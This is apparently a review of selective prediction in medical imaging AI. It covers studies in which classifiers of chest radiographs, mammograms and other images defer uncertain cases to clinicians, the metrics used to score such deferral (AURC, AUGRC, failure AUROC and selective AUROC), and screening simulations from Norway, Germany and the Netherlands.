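Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for errors that class probabilities would not reveal. They rotated 42,918 test images from MIMIC-CXR by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction and measured how much each image's internal representation changed. They divided the images into four groups by the stability of these representations and tested models for four findings.

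The least stable group had the highest average confidence, but its sensitivity was about 0.25 to 0.30 lower than in the more stable groups. One model for pleural effusion had an average confidence of 0.906 on the least stable images and 0.770 on the most stable. A confidence threshold would therefore keep many of the least stable images instead of deferring them to clinicians, even though the model missed the largest share of disease in that group.

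Deferring the unstable images would not necessarily lower selective risk. Judging from the confidence figures for the effusion model, only about 7% of the least stable images showed an effusion, compared with about a third of the most stable. Much of the high confidence was on images that really were clear, and the AUROC for detecting disease was also highest in the least stable group. That group's overall error rate may therefore have been no higher than that of the more stable images, even though its sensitivity was low. Shu and colleagues did not compute a risk–coverage curve or compare deferring the least stable quarter with deferring the least confident quarter. Their score looks more promising as an extra check on negative answers than as a replacement for the class probability.

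### Entropy and confidence intervals

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tested two deferral rules on one network for four findings: enlarged heart, effusion, edema and consolidation. One rule defers a finding if its entropy is too high. The other puts an interval around the probability and defers if the interval contains the cut-off, typically 0.5. As they describe it, the interval's width depends on the finding, not the image. If so, both rules defer a finding when its probability is too close to 0.5. For any one finding, they would rank the images identically and differ only in how many they defer.

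The team calculated selective AUROC for the entropy rule on three public datasets. It rose in eight of the 12 dataset–finding combinations and fell in the other four. Three of the falls were on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ChestX-ray14 dataset. For consolidation there, the AUROC dropped from 0.733 to 0.680 even though the model deferred 43% of the images. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC rose for all four findings, but by no more than about 0.005, and the model deferred only 1–3% of images. For three of those findings, the entropy threshold was so close to the maximum that the model deferred only images with predicted probabilities between roughly 0.46 and 0.54.

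Deferring uncertain images can lower selective AUROC when a finding is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 radiographs show consolidation. The model gives six of them probabilities around 0.5 and the other four, along with nearly all the healthy images, probabilities near zero. Deferring the images with mid-range probabilities removes the six diseased images that the model ranked above most healthy ones and leaves the four it missed. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar problem in models that combined several types of intensive-care data. Those models often assigned high uncertainty to correct answers and low uncertainty to wrong ones, particularly for less common conditions, and deferral could make performance substantially worse.

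In the paper by Aperstein and colleagues, the gain from deferring images by entropy is larger in the summary figures than in the results for individual findings. The summary gives an average AUROC of 0.79 without deferral, 0.81 when deferring by intervals and 0.83 when deferring by entropy, but averaging the results for the four findings gives 0.79, 0.79 and 0.80. For consolidation, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.77 when deferring by entropy.

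The comparison is fair in one respect, since the classifier was the same before and after deferral and any change must come from the choice of images. But comparing deferral with full coverage cannot show that entropy is a better score than the class probability, and for yes-or-no findings with a cut-off of 0.5, entropy cannot be better. The rule for whole images is also lenient because it accepts an image if the model is confident about any one of the four findings. A radiograph with a clearly normal heart could therefore avoid deferral despite serious doubt about edema.

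*Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (ApartsinProjects, 2026), a revised manuscript, reports more consistent gains using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Deferring 30% of cases raised balanced accuracy by 0.04 to 0.09 for all four findings on 11,212 NIH images, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The benefit also appeared on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, a Spanish dataset. These results do not necessarily conflict with the AUROC results, because balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off and AUROC does not. The gain is useful but modest, given that nearly a third of cases were deferred.

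### A chain of checks for edema

*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. The system starts with one network's probability of edema and a measure of how unusual the image is. If the probability is high enough and the image is not too unusual, the system can accept the network's answer. Otherwise, it can run test-time augmentation, take a vote among four networks, or send the image to a vision-language model, which suggests a label and defers the case. One version follows these steps in a fixed order, and in another a language model chooses the next step.

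The test used 1,000 NIH radiographs in five rounds of training and testing. When each model classified 80% of the images and deferred the rest, the version with the language model had a selective risk (the error rate on the images it classified) of 1.4%, compared with 6.5–9.1% for four single networks. With selective risk capped at 5%, the version with the language model classified 98.9% of the images, compared with 59–69% for the single networks.

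Most of this advantage existed before the system deferred any images. At full coverage it was right 95.3% of the time, so its average error rate of 4.7% already met the 5% limit, and coverage close to 100% was almost guaranteed. The table converts the published rates into errors per 100 images for both versions and the two best single networks.

| System | Errors at full coverage | Errors among the 20 deferred images | Errors among the 80 retained images |
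|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| EfficientNet-v2 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| AT-CXR, fixed order | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| AT-CXR, language model | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Compared with EfficientNet-v2, the language-model version made 7.5 fewer errors per 100 images at full coverage and 4.1 fewer after deferral. A larger share of its errors fell among the deferred images (about 76% against 57%), but it may not have ranked the images better. That share favors the more accurate system, because 20 deferrals had to catch only about five errors rather than 12. Failure AUROC would have been a better test of ranking, but Li and colleagues did not report it.

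The baselines were also weak. The four single networks are the same four designs that make up the system's committee, but the obvious comparison, a plain average of their probabilities, is missing. Without it, we cannot tell how much the chain of checks adds to an ordinary ensemble. A selective risk of 1.4% means only about 11 errors among 800 retained images, and the standard deviation across the five rounds was 1.7 percentage points. Half of the test images showed edema, compared with 1.6% in the pooled data that Aperstein and colleagues used, so the error rates would not carry over to ordinary practice.

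### A learned gate for ensembles

Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, trained a small second network, called a gate, to predict when an ensemble is wrong. They report that it reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) by an average of 68.2% across 12 medical imaging datasets compared with a standard ensemble. This baseline is fairer than the one in the edema study because it has the same number of networks and ranks images by their highest average class probability.

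It is less clear what the gate adds to that probability. The paper describes the gate's two inputs as the ensemble's confidence and its internal disagreement, but the formulas define them as the highest average class probability and the entropy of the average probabilities. Neither measures disagreement directly. If two networks both give a probability of 0.5 for one image, but give 0 and 1 for another, the average is 0.5 for both images, so the gate receives the same inputs whether the networks agree fully or disagree completely.

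For a yes-or-no task, either input can be calculated from the other, so the two carry the same information. The gate could improve the ranking only by reversing part of it, for instance by treating an average confidence of 0.8 as safer than one of 0.9. Such a reversal might reflect a real pattern, but it could easily arise by chance in a small sample. The paper also allows more reliable networks to be given more weight in the average. If the baseline did not use the same weights, its classifier would differ from the gated system's.

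Hong and colleagues give detailed results for six of the 12 datasets, and only one of these, COVID-QU-Ex, contains chest radiographs. AURC on this dataset fell from 0.0028 to 0.0018 (36%) with three networks and from 0.0009 to 0.0008 (11%) with five. Both reductions are well below the average of 68.2%.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 420 radiographs. With five networks, the standard ensemble deferred 40 of them and the new system deferred 18, and each left one error among the retained cases. Most of this difference probably comes from where each method set its threshold rather than from better ranking, because the AURC values are almost the same. The lower number of deferrals may therefore not be a real saving in radiologists' time.

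Some of the largest gains come from even smaller samples. On a dataset of head CT scans, AURC fell by 73% with five networks, from 0.0334 to 0.0089. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images, of which the standard ensemble deferred five and the new system two. Each left two errors. An average over datasets gives this result as much weight as one from hundreds of images. Better evidence comes from a tuberculosis dataset, where the gate had a failure AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.955 for a score based on how predictions changed during training. Failure AUROC directly measures how well a score ranks errors above correct predictions, but showing a general advantage would require repeating the comparison on larger datasets.

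### Results on mammograms

There appears to be no published risk–coverage study on CMMD, VinDr-Mammo, CBIS-DDSM or EMBED, so the error rate at, say, 80% coverage is unknown for the main public mammography datasets. A comparison of eight uncertainty measures does concern cancer, but it uses Dutch screening data from outside these datasets.

The closest result on mammograms is about breast density, the proportion of dense tissue, which radiologists rate in four categories. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* used 108,230 mammograms from 33 sites, with 30% set aside for testing. The conformal sets were meant to contain the radiologist's rating 95% of the time. The researchers removed every image whose set listed all four categories.

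Deferring 56% of the images raised agreement with the radiologists on the remaining images from 0.61 to 0.72, measured by a weighted kappa on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The classifier did not change, so the gain came from choosing which images to keep. The study did not test whether deferring the same number by class probability would have done as well.

Removing these images also weakened the 95% guarantee for the rest. The deferred images had sets with all four categories, which always include the right one. If the sets included the right category for 95% of all images and 100% of the deferred 56%, they did so for only about 89% of the other 44%. The study reports a shortfall of about 7 percentage points, close to this estimate of about 6.

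Other mammography studies estimate uncertainty but don't use it to defer cases. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information*, for example, uses a model's uncertainty about whether a mass is malignant to predict a radiologist's category of suspicion. On VinDr-Mammo, *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.801 with no cases deferred. The model was identifying examinations that radiologists had rated as suspicious, a task it had not been trained for. VinDr-Mammo has no biopsy results, so a deferral study on it could not show how many cancers the model had missed.

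## How are results at many coverage levels reduced to one number?

A test on 1,000 images has 1,000 possible coverage levels, one for each number of cases retained. To compare methods, researchers either pick one level or average over all of them. This choice can change which method looks better, because one may make fewer errors at 50% coverage and the other at 90%. Two ways of averaging can also rank the same methods in opposite orders.

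### The formulas

Sort the N test cases from the most to the least confident answer. Let e₁ be 1 if the most confident answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, let e₂ do the same for the second, and so on. When the model retains the k most confident cases,

selective risk R(k) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

generalized risk G(k) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / N

Averaging over every k gives the two areas:

AURC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)] / N

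AUGRC = [G(1) + G(2) + … + G(N)] / N

Failure AUROC instead compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

failure AUROC = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence / all pairs

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Selective risk | If the model answers a patient's case, how likely is the answer to be wrong? |
| Generalized risk | What share of all patients will get a wrong answer from the model? |
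| AURC | What is the error rate among retained cases, averaged over all coverage levels? |
| AUGRC | What share of all cases are silent failures, averaged over all coverage levels? |
| Failure AUROC | How well does the confidence score separate right answers from wrong ones? |

AURC and AUGRC depend both on how many errors the model makes and on how well its confidence ranks them. Traub and colleagues, who proposed AUGRC, show how the two parts combine. If a is the accuracy at full coverage, then

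AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

In the thyroid ultrasound study, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, the model classified 88.8% of images correctly, so perfect ranking would give an AUGRC of about 0.006 and random ranking about 0.056. The plain class probability did best of the three scores in the study, with an AUGRC of 0.023, which corresponds to a failure AUROC of about 0.83.

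*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that failure AUROC, used on its own, can rank a worse classifier higher. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 images and has a failure AUROC of 0.80. A second model gives the same answers with the same confidence, except on the 50 images with the lowest confidence, which the first model got right and the second gets wrong. The second model makes twice as many errors, but its failure AUROC is 0.92 because the new errors have the lowest confidence and are therefore easy to detect. Its AUGRC is worse, at 0.0120 against 0.0108.

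*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumors, notes that failure AUROC may also look too good when errors are rare. If a model makes 10 errors on 1,000 images and has a failure AUROC of 0.95, then on average about 50 correct answers have lower confidence than a given error, and a clinic would have to defer them to catch it. The study therefore adds average precision, which summarizes the share of deferred answers that are wrong across thresholds.

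### Measures at one working point

A clinic uses one threshold, so it needs the figures for that threshold. These are usually the selective risk at a fixed coverage, such as 80%, and the coverage at a fixed selective risk, such as 5%.

Reporting coverage at 5% risk requires a rule for choosing among coverage levels, because selective risk does not rise steadily as coverage grows and can cross 5% more than once. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 images, the model's tenth most confident answer is its first error and the next error comes much later. Selective risk jumps to 10% at the tenth image, falls back to 5% at the twentieth and may stay below that for several hundred more. Coverage is 0.9% if the researchers stop just before risk first exceeds 5%, but it could be 60% if they take the largest coverage that meets the limit, which is how Pugnana and colleagues define the problem.

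A single working point is a poor basis for a general comparison of methods. Traub and colleagues compare it to judging an ordinary classifier by its sensitivity at one specificity. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports both AURC, which summarizes performance across coverage levels, and selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

### How much the most confident errors count

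Suppose a model gives ten answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the second-highest confidence, AURC is 0.193 and AUGRC is 0.09. If it has the highest confidence, AURC rises to 0.293, but AUGRC rises only to 0.10.

The difference comes entirely from the working point at which the model retains a single case. With the error in second place, selective risk is 0 for one retained case, 1/2 for two, 1/3 for three and so on down to 1/10 for ten, which averages 0.193. Moving the error to first place changes only the first figure, from 0 to 1, and raises the average by 0.1. Generalized risk for one retained case rises from 0 to 0.1, which raises its average by 0.01. A clinic that retained eight of the ten cases would have an error rate of 1 in 8 with either ordering.

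The table adds three more cases.

| Place of the wrong answers, from most confident | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 90% | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 90% | 0.11 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 1st | 90% | 0.00 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The imbalance grows in larger tests. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error on a case ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of an error in AURC as −ln(u), where u is the share of cases with higher confidence, so the weight grows without limit as u approaches zero.

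Traub and colleagues argue that this makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods. They set out five requirements for a summary measure:

- It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the confidence ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should have a simple interpretation in terms of ranking, as AUROC does.
- It should work with any confidence score, including one that isn't a probability.
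- It should work with other definitions of error than right or wrong.

By their account, only AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC does not account for the model's accuracy and works only when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. AURC can improve when the model gets worse, as in the last two rows of the table. The model with three errors is less accurate and ranks its errors less well than the model with two, yet its AURC is lower, and so better. The three-error model has the lower selective risk only when both models retain the same number of cases and that number is three or fewer.

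The choice of measure also affects how confidence scores rank on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six image datasets, one of them medical (slides of lymph-node tissue). Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. The rankings under each measure were stable when the team resampled the test images 500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

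In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, but the result was largely determined by a few at the very top of its confidence ranking, where the images were ambiguous or mislabeled. The same could easily happen on CheXpert, where a mistake by the labeling program can make a confident correct answer look like an error.

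Published values also depend on small conventions. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points of the generalized-risk curve with straight lines, which would give 0.085 and 0.095 in the ten-answer example instead of 0.09 and 0.10. The formula based on accuracy and failure AUROC gives the same lower values. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but it is larger for a model with more errors, so the choice of convention can reverse the ranking of two close models. When several cases have the same confidence, both that paper and *ShiftGuard* average over their possible orders so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the image files.

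### The case for weighting confident errors more

The best argument for AURC is that a clinic cannot remove a highly confident error by adjusting the threshold, unless it defers nearly everything. Three of the researchers who proposed AUGRC had recommended AURC two years earlier, in the paper by Jaeger and colleagues. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but kept a version of AURC, because the study focused mainly on errors at low coverage. Switching to AUGRC would have made little difference in that study, since the two measures ranked the methods similarly (a correlation of 0.91).

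A hospital that planned to automate only the safest fifth of its cases might reason the same way. But AUGRC already counts an error at every threshold where the misclassified case is retained. AURC gives some errors extra weight because it divides by the number of retained cases even when that number is tiny, and no hospital would install a model to read 1% of its images. A better solution is to average over the coverage levels that the hospital would actually consider, say 15% to 30%. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC that does this, and Jaeger and colleagues also allow for measures limited to certain coverage levels. Over such a narrow range, the choice between averaging selective risk and generalized risk matters much less.

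### Why selective AUROC can fall while errors fall

Selective AUROC ranks the retained cases by their probability of disease, not by confidence:

selective AUROC = retained diseased–healthy pairs in which the diseased case has the higher probability / all retained diseased–healthy pairs

As in the earlier consolidation example, deferring cases with intermediate probabilities can lower this figure when disease is rare. The error rate can fall at the same time, because most of the retained cases are healthy and easy to classify.

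Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, measured this on data about 37,500 borrowers, 6.7% of whom later got into financial distress. They compared deferral by class probability with their own rule, which selects cases to raise the AUROC.

| Deferral rule | Target coverage | Selective AUROC | Error rate | Share in distress among retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
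| Class probability | 99% | 0.861 | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Class probability | 75% | 0.738 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Rule for AUROC | 99% | 0.868 | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Rule for AUROC | 75% | 0.904 | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Deferring by class probability cut the error rate by about two thirds, to 2.0%. However, the deferred quarter of the borrowers included about three quarters of those who got into distress. Calling every remaining borrower safe would have given an error rate of 2.1%, so the model was barely better than no model for those borrowers.

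The rule for AUROC defers a different band of cases, whose scores are low for a borrower in distress but high for one who is not. When distress is rare, this band lies well below a probability of 0.5. Deferring it left the mix of borrowers almost unchanged and raised selective AUROC, but hardly reduced the error rate.

The same fall can occur with medical images. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) found that selective AUROC dipped at high deferral rates, once the models had begun to defer images they had classified confidently and correctly. It rose again when only a few images remained and nearly all the answers on them were right.

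Selective AUROC measures how well a model ranks the retained patients, but a clinic acts on the model's answer at a fixed cut-off. A rise or fall in selective AUROC therefore doesn't establish whether the model is safe to use alone. It is more useful as a warning, because a fall in selective AUROC while the error rate improves may mean that the retained cases contain little disease and that the model is missing much of it.

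### Missed disease and false alarms

In their usual form, AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, as selective risk does. Suppose two models each retain 800 mammograms and make eight errors on them, a selective risk of 1%. One misses seven cancers and raises one false alarm, and the other misses one cancer and raises seven false alarms. If their errors also have the same positions in the confidence ranking, the models have identical AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC.

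Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared an ensemble of two networks with the better of the two on 917 images of single cells from Pap smears, the samples used in cervical screening. The ensemble halved AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, but missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. The difference of four could be chance, but AURC alone would not show that difference, or how many of the 14 missed cells would not be referred to a clinician at a given threshold.

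One remedy is to replace the 0 or 1 for each answer with a penalty that depends on the type of error. If a missed cancer counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the model with seven missed cancers has a weighted selective risk of 71/800, or 0.089, compared with 17/800, or 0.021, for the other model. AURC and AUGRC can both use such penalties, although AUGRC can then exceed 0.5. Failure AUROC cannot use them because it treats every answer as simply right or wrong.

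As in Chow's rule, costs should also affect which cases the model defers. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a rule for language models that applies equally well here. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L and a deferral costs C, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

Suppose there is no penalty for deferral, a penalty of 4 for a false alarm and a penalty of 99 for a missed cancer. The model should then answer "cancer" when it is at least 80% sure, but "no cancer" only when it is at least 99% sure, which requires a separate confidence threshold for each answer.

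People can disagree about how heavily to penalize each outcome, so a test should also report the number of missed cases, which a clinic can judge directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) does this for an eye disease caused by diabetes. On one dataset, deferring about 20% of the images reduced missed cases from 129 to 72, so more than half of the patients originally missed would still have been wrongly cleared.

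### How a sound test sets and checks the threshold

The thyroid ultrasound study, which used 5,000 images, shows how to keep the images used to set the thresholds separate from those used to measure the result. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained five networks on 3,000 images, then used 400 to choose when to stop training, 200 to adjust the probabilities and another 400 to set the thresholds. They then applied the fixed thresholds once to the remaining 1,000. Over the five rounds, every image served as a test image once.

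The policy first deferred images on which the five networks disagreed too much, with the limit set so that 80% of the threshold-setting images would pass. For the remaining images, it suggested "no biopsy" if the probability of cancer was low enough and "biopsy" if it was high enough, and deferred those in between. The researchers chose the two probability cut-offs to reach a negative predictive value of 98% and a positive predictive value of 95%.

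A report should state the achieved coverage next to the intended coverage. In the thyroid study, the first step alone was meant to defer 20% of images, but radiologists would have received 31.1% of the test images. The share ranged from 22.9% to 39.3% across the five rounds. One reason is that 400 images are too few to set the cut-offs reliably. The cut-off for "no biopsy" was a cancer probability of 0.01 in one round and 0.38 in another.

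Unequal coverage can also make a comparison between methods misleading. On one loan dataset that Pugnana and Ruggieri tested, deferral by class probability was meant to retain 75% of cases but retained only 65%. A method that defers more cases than intended may have a low selective risk for that reason alone.

The same applies to targets on predictive values. The thyroid study reports an average negative predictive value of 97.8% over the five rounds, slightly below its 98% target. But across all rounds combined, 14 of the 443 images that received a "no biopsy" suggestion were malignant, which gives 96.8%. The average is higher because it weights every round equally, regardless of how many suggestions each produced. The 14 images were 0.4% of all malignant images, and another 19.8% went to radiologists. Reporting all of these figures is better than choosing one, since a patient told that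 no biopsy is needed will care most about the 14 in 443.

Finally, the test needs confidence intervals, which should treat the patient as the unit. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws patients at random with replacement, takes all the images of each patient drawn, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a thousand times or more. Suppose a model has a selective risk of 4% on 1,000 retained images, four from each of 250 patients. If the images are independent, the 95% interval is about 4% plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. If the model is always either right or wrong on all four images of a patient, there are effectively only 250 independent observations, and the margin doubles to 2.4 points.

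The interval should also account for random variation in the chosen threshold. In some analyses, the thyroid study did this by resampling the images used to set the threshold along with the test images. It could not resample by patient because the public dataset does not record which images belong to the same person. If some patients contributed several images, the study's intervals are probably too narrow.

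## What share of cases could a model read alone in clinical practice?

A test can measure a model's errors at every coverage level, but a clinic has to choose one level. It can base the choice on how much reading time it wants to save, what share of disease it is willing to miss, or how it weighs the harm of a missed cancer against the work of reading a case. These approaches can lead to very different coverage on the same images.

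*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* covers 122,969 screening examinations from Norway, each read by two radiologists, who found cancer in 0.61% of them. An AI system later scored every examination from 1 (low suspicion) to 10 (high suspicion). The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the system had called the low-scoring examinations normal without a radiologist reading them.

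### Starting from reading time

In the Norwegian data, a program short of radiologists could have halved its reading by clearing mammograms scored 1 to 5. The detection rate would have dropped only from 0.61% to 0.60%, while the recall rate would have dropped from 3.2% to 2.6%. Clearing those scored 1 to 9 would have removed about 90% of the reading, but the detection rate would have dropped to 0.53%, so about one in eight detected cancers would have been missed.

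The share of examinations cleared overstates the time saved, because normal mammograms are quicker to read. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI-supported group as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. If radiologists skipped the tagged examinations, they would save about 46% of their reading time.

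### Starting from missed disease

A program can instead set a minimum sensitivity, such as 99%, and clear as many cases as that minimum allows. Setting a minimum negative predictive value gives little protection when disease is rare. Clearing 90% of the Norwegian examinations would have missed one in eight of the cancers that radiologists found, but the negative predictive value, counting only those cancers, would still have been about 99.9%.

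In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested a device on 522 British chest radiographs. Their main measure was negative predictive value, although a device that called every radiograph normal would have scored about 88% on that measure.

### Starting from costs

The third approach compares the expected cost of clearing a mammogram with the expected cost of having a radiologist read it. Let p be the probability that the woman has cancer, s the share of cancers that a radiologist finds, and M the cost of a missed cancer, measured in readings. Then

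cost of clearing = p × M

cost of reading = 1 + p × (1 − s) × M

The second formula includes the cancers that the radiologist would miss anyway. Reading is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 / (s × M)

If missing a cancer is as bad as doing 500 readings, and a radiologist finds 85% of cancers, a model should clear a mammogram alone only when the chance of cancer is below 1/425, or about 0.24%. A mammogram that the model rates 99.5% likely to be normal has a 0.5% chance of cancer, so the model should still defer. Clearing it would carry an average burden equal to 2.5 readings. Having a radiologist read it would carry a burden of about 1.4, counting both the reading and the chance of a missed cancer. The figure for the German program as a whole is already 99.4%, so the image has added very little information.

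Counting the radiologist's false alarms raises the limit somewhat. If the radiologist would recall 4% of healthy women, and each needless recall costs as much as 20 readings, the limit rises to about 0.42%, but the model in the example should still defer.

The value of M is a judgment, but existing programs give some indication of it. In the external test data of *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a single German radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists found between them. At 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the second reader finds about 0.8 more per 1,000, or one extra cancer for roughly every 1,260 extra readings. A program that uses double reading therefore operates as if missing a cancer is at least as bad as doing that many extra readings. With M at 1,260, the limit falls to about 0.09%.

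The same arithmetic shows what the Norwegian radiologists' time bought at each level of suspicion.

| AI score | Share of examinations | Cancers found per 10,000 examinations in the program | Readings per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | about 50% | 1 | about 10,000 |
| 6–9 | about 40% | 7 | about 1,100 |
| 10 | about 10% | 53 | about 40 |

The figure for the lowest scores is rough because it comes from the difference between two rounded rates, but few programs would knowingly do 10,000 readings to find one cancer. The choice is less clear for the middle group. A program willing to do up to 500 readings to find one cancer would let the model read these cases alone, while one willing to do up to 1,260 would keep clinicians reading them.

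Using the rule on individual women requires the model's lowest probabilities to be accurate. Among 10,000 women with a true cancer probability of 0.24%, the expected number of cancers is 24, but chance could easily produce 15 or 33. A developer would need tens of thousands of examinations near the limit to check that a predicted probability of 0.24% is accurate.

### Simulations in Germany and the Netherlands

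Leibig and colleagues simulated decision referral with a lower threshold for normal examinations and an upper threshold for suspicious ones. Examinations between the two thresholds kept the original radiologist's decision. The team set the lower threshold to reach a sensitivity of 95% to 99% on separate validation data, and the upper threshold to reach a specificity of 95% to 99%.

The external test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers weighted the cases to match the mix in the German program. Each cell below gives the sensitivity and then the specificity of the model and radiologist together.

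| Lower threshold (sensitivity) | Normal examinations cleared | Upper threshold 99% | Upper threshold 98% | Upper threshold 97% | Upper threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8 / 95.9 | 88.3 / 95.2 | 89.0 / 94.5 | 90.6 / 92.9 |
| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4 / 95.0 | 89.8 / 94.3 | 90.6 / 93.7 | 92.1 / 92.1 |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3 / 94.4 | 90.7 / 93.7 | 91.5 / 93.0 | 93.0 / 91.4 |
| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6 / 94.0 | 91.0 / 93.3 | 91.8 / 92.6 | 93.3 / 91.0 |

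A radiologist working without AI had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The model was worse on both measures when it answered every case, at 84.6% and 91.3%. But at eight of the 16 settings in the table, the model and radiologist together were better than the radiologist alone on both measures. The paper's main setting, with thresholds of 97% and 98%, cleared 63.0% of normal examinations. Adding the roughly 2% that the model flagged as suspicious gives a coverage of about 65%.

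The gain in sensitivity comes from the upper threshold, where the model flags cancers that one of the radiologists had missed. Clearing examinations cannot raise sensitivity, because it can only turn a positive reading into a negative one. With the upper threshold fixed at 98%, sensitivity falls from 91.0% to 88.3% as the share cleared rises from 44.5% to 73.8%.

Comparing the model with one radiologist also overstates its performance relative to the German program, which uses two. Screening had found every cancer in the dataset, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. If the model cleared examinations in place of both readers, the program would miss any cancers among them, and these data could not show whether the model made up for those misses by finding cancers that both readers had overlooked. Vara, the company that developed the software, funded the study and employed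 several of its authors.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands gave the model a harder task by letting it replace both radiologists. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their dataset of 41,469 examinations from 15,522 women in Utrecht, with 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers. They divided the women into two equal groups, set the thresholds on one and tested them on the other. They tried eight uncertainty measures, according to HealthDay (2025). They chose the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region in the images.

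When the model was certain, its answer was final, whether that meant sending a woman home or recalling her. Two radiologists read the rest. The model was certain about 38% of examinations, and the results for the whole group were almost the same as with double reading throughout:

| | Model and radiologists | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

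The 332 cancers imply a detection rate of 8.0 per 1,000, so the published rates may not count all of them.

The model's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, so its uncertainty measure separated the cases the model read well from those it read less well. But its sensitivity on the certain examinations was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. RSNA shows the only screen-detected cancer that the strategy would have missed, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts of a 52-year-old woman. One of her two radiologists had also read the mammogram as normal.

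Cancer was about as common in the 38% of examinations where the model's prediction was certain (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain ones (8.6), because the certain group included some obvious cancers as well as normal examinations. The model would have made 19% of all recall decisions with no radiologist involved. Radiologists could check those recalls with little extra reading, since they would affect fewer than 1% of all women.

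### Live screening

PRAIM tested decision referral in actual screening, but radiologists still read every mammogram, so it did not test a model reading alone. The software tagged some examinations as normal and triggered a "safety net" alert if a radiologist dismissed an examination it rated highly suspicious. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 screened, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without it. The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred it for examinations tagged as normal, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

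Radiologists in PRAIM also read the examinations tagged as normal, so the study shows how many cancers they would have missed by skipping them. Those 262,055 examinations accounted for 45 of the cancers detected, or 1.6%. At two readings per examination, that is about 11,600 readings for each cancer found, close to the estimate for the lower half of the Norwegian scores.

The true number of visible cancers may be higher, because the normal tag could have made radiologists less attentive. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group, whose readers did not see the tag. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so this difference is only weak evidence of such an effect.

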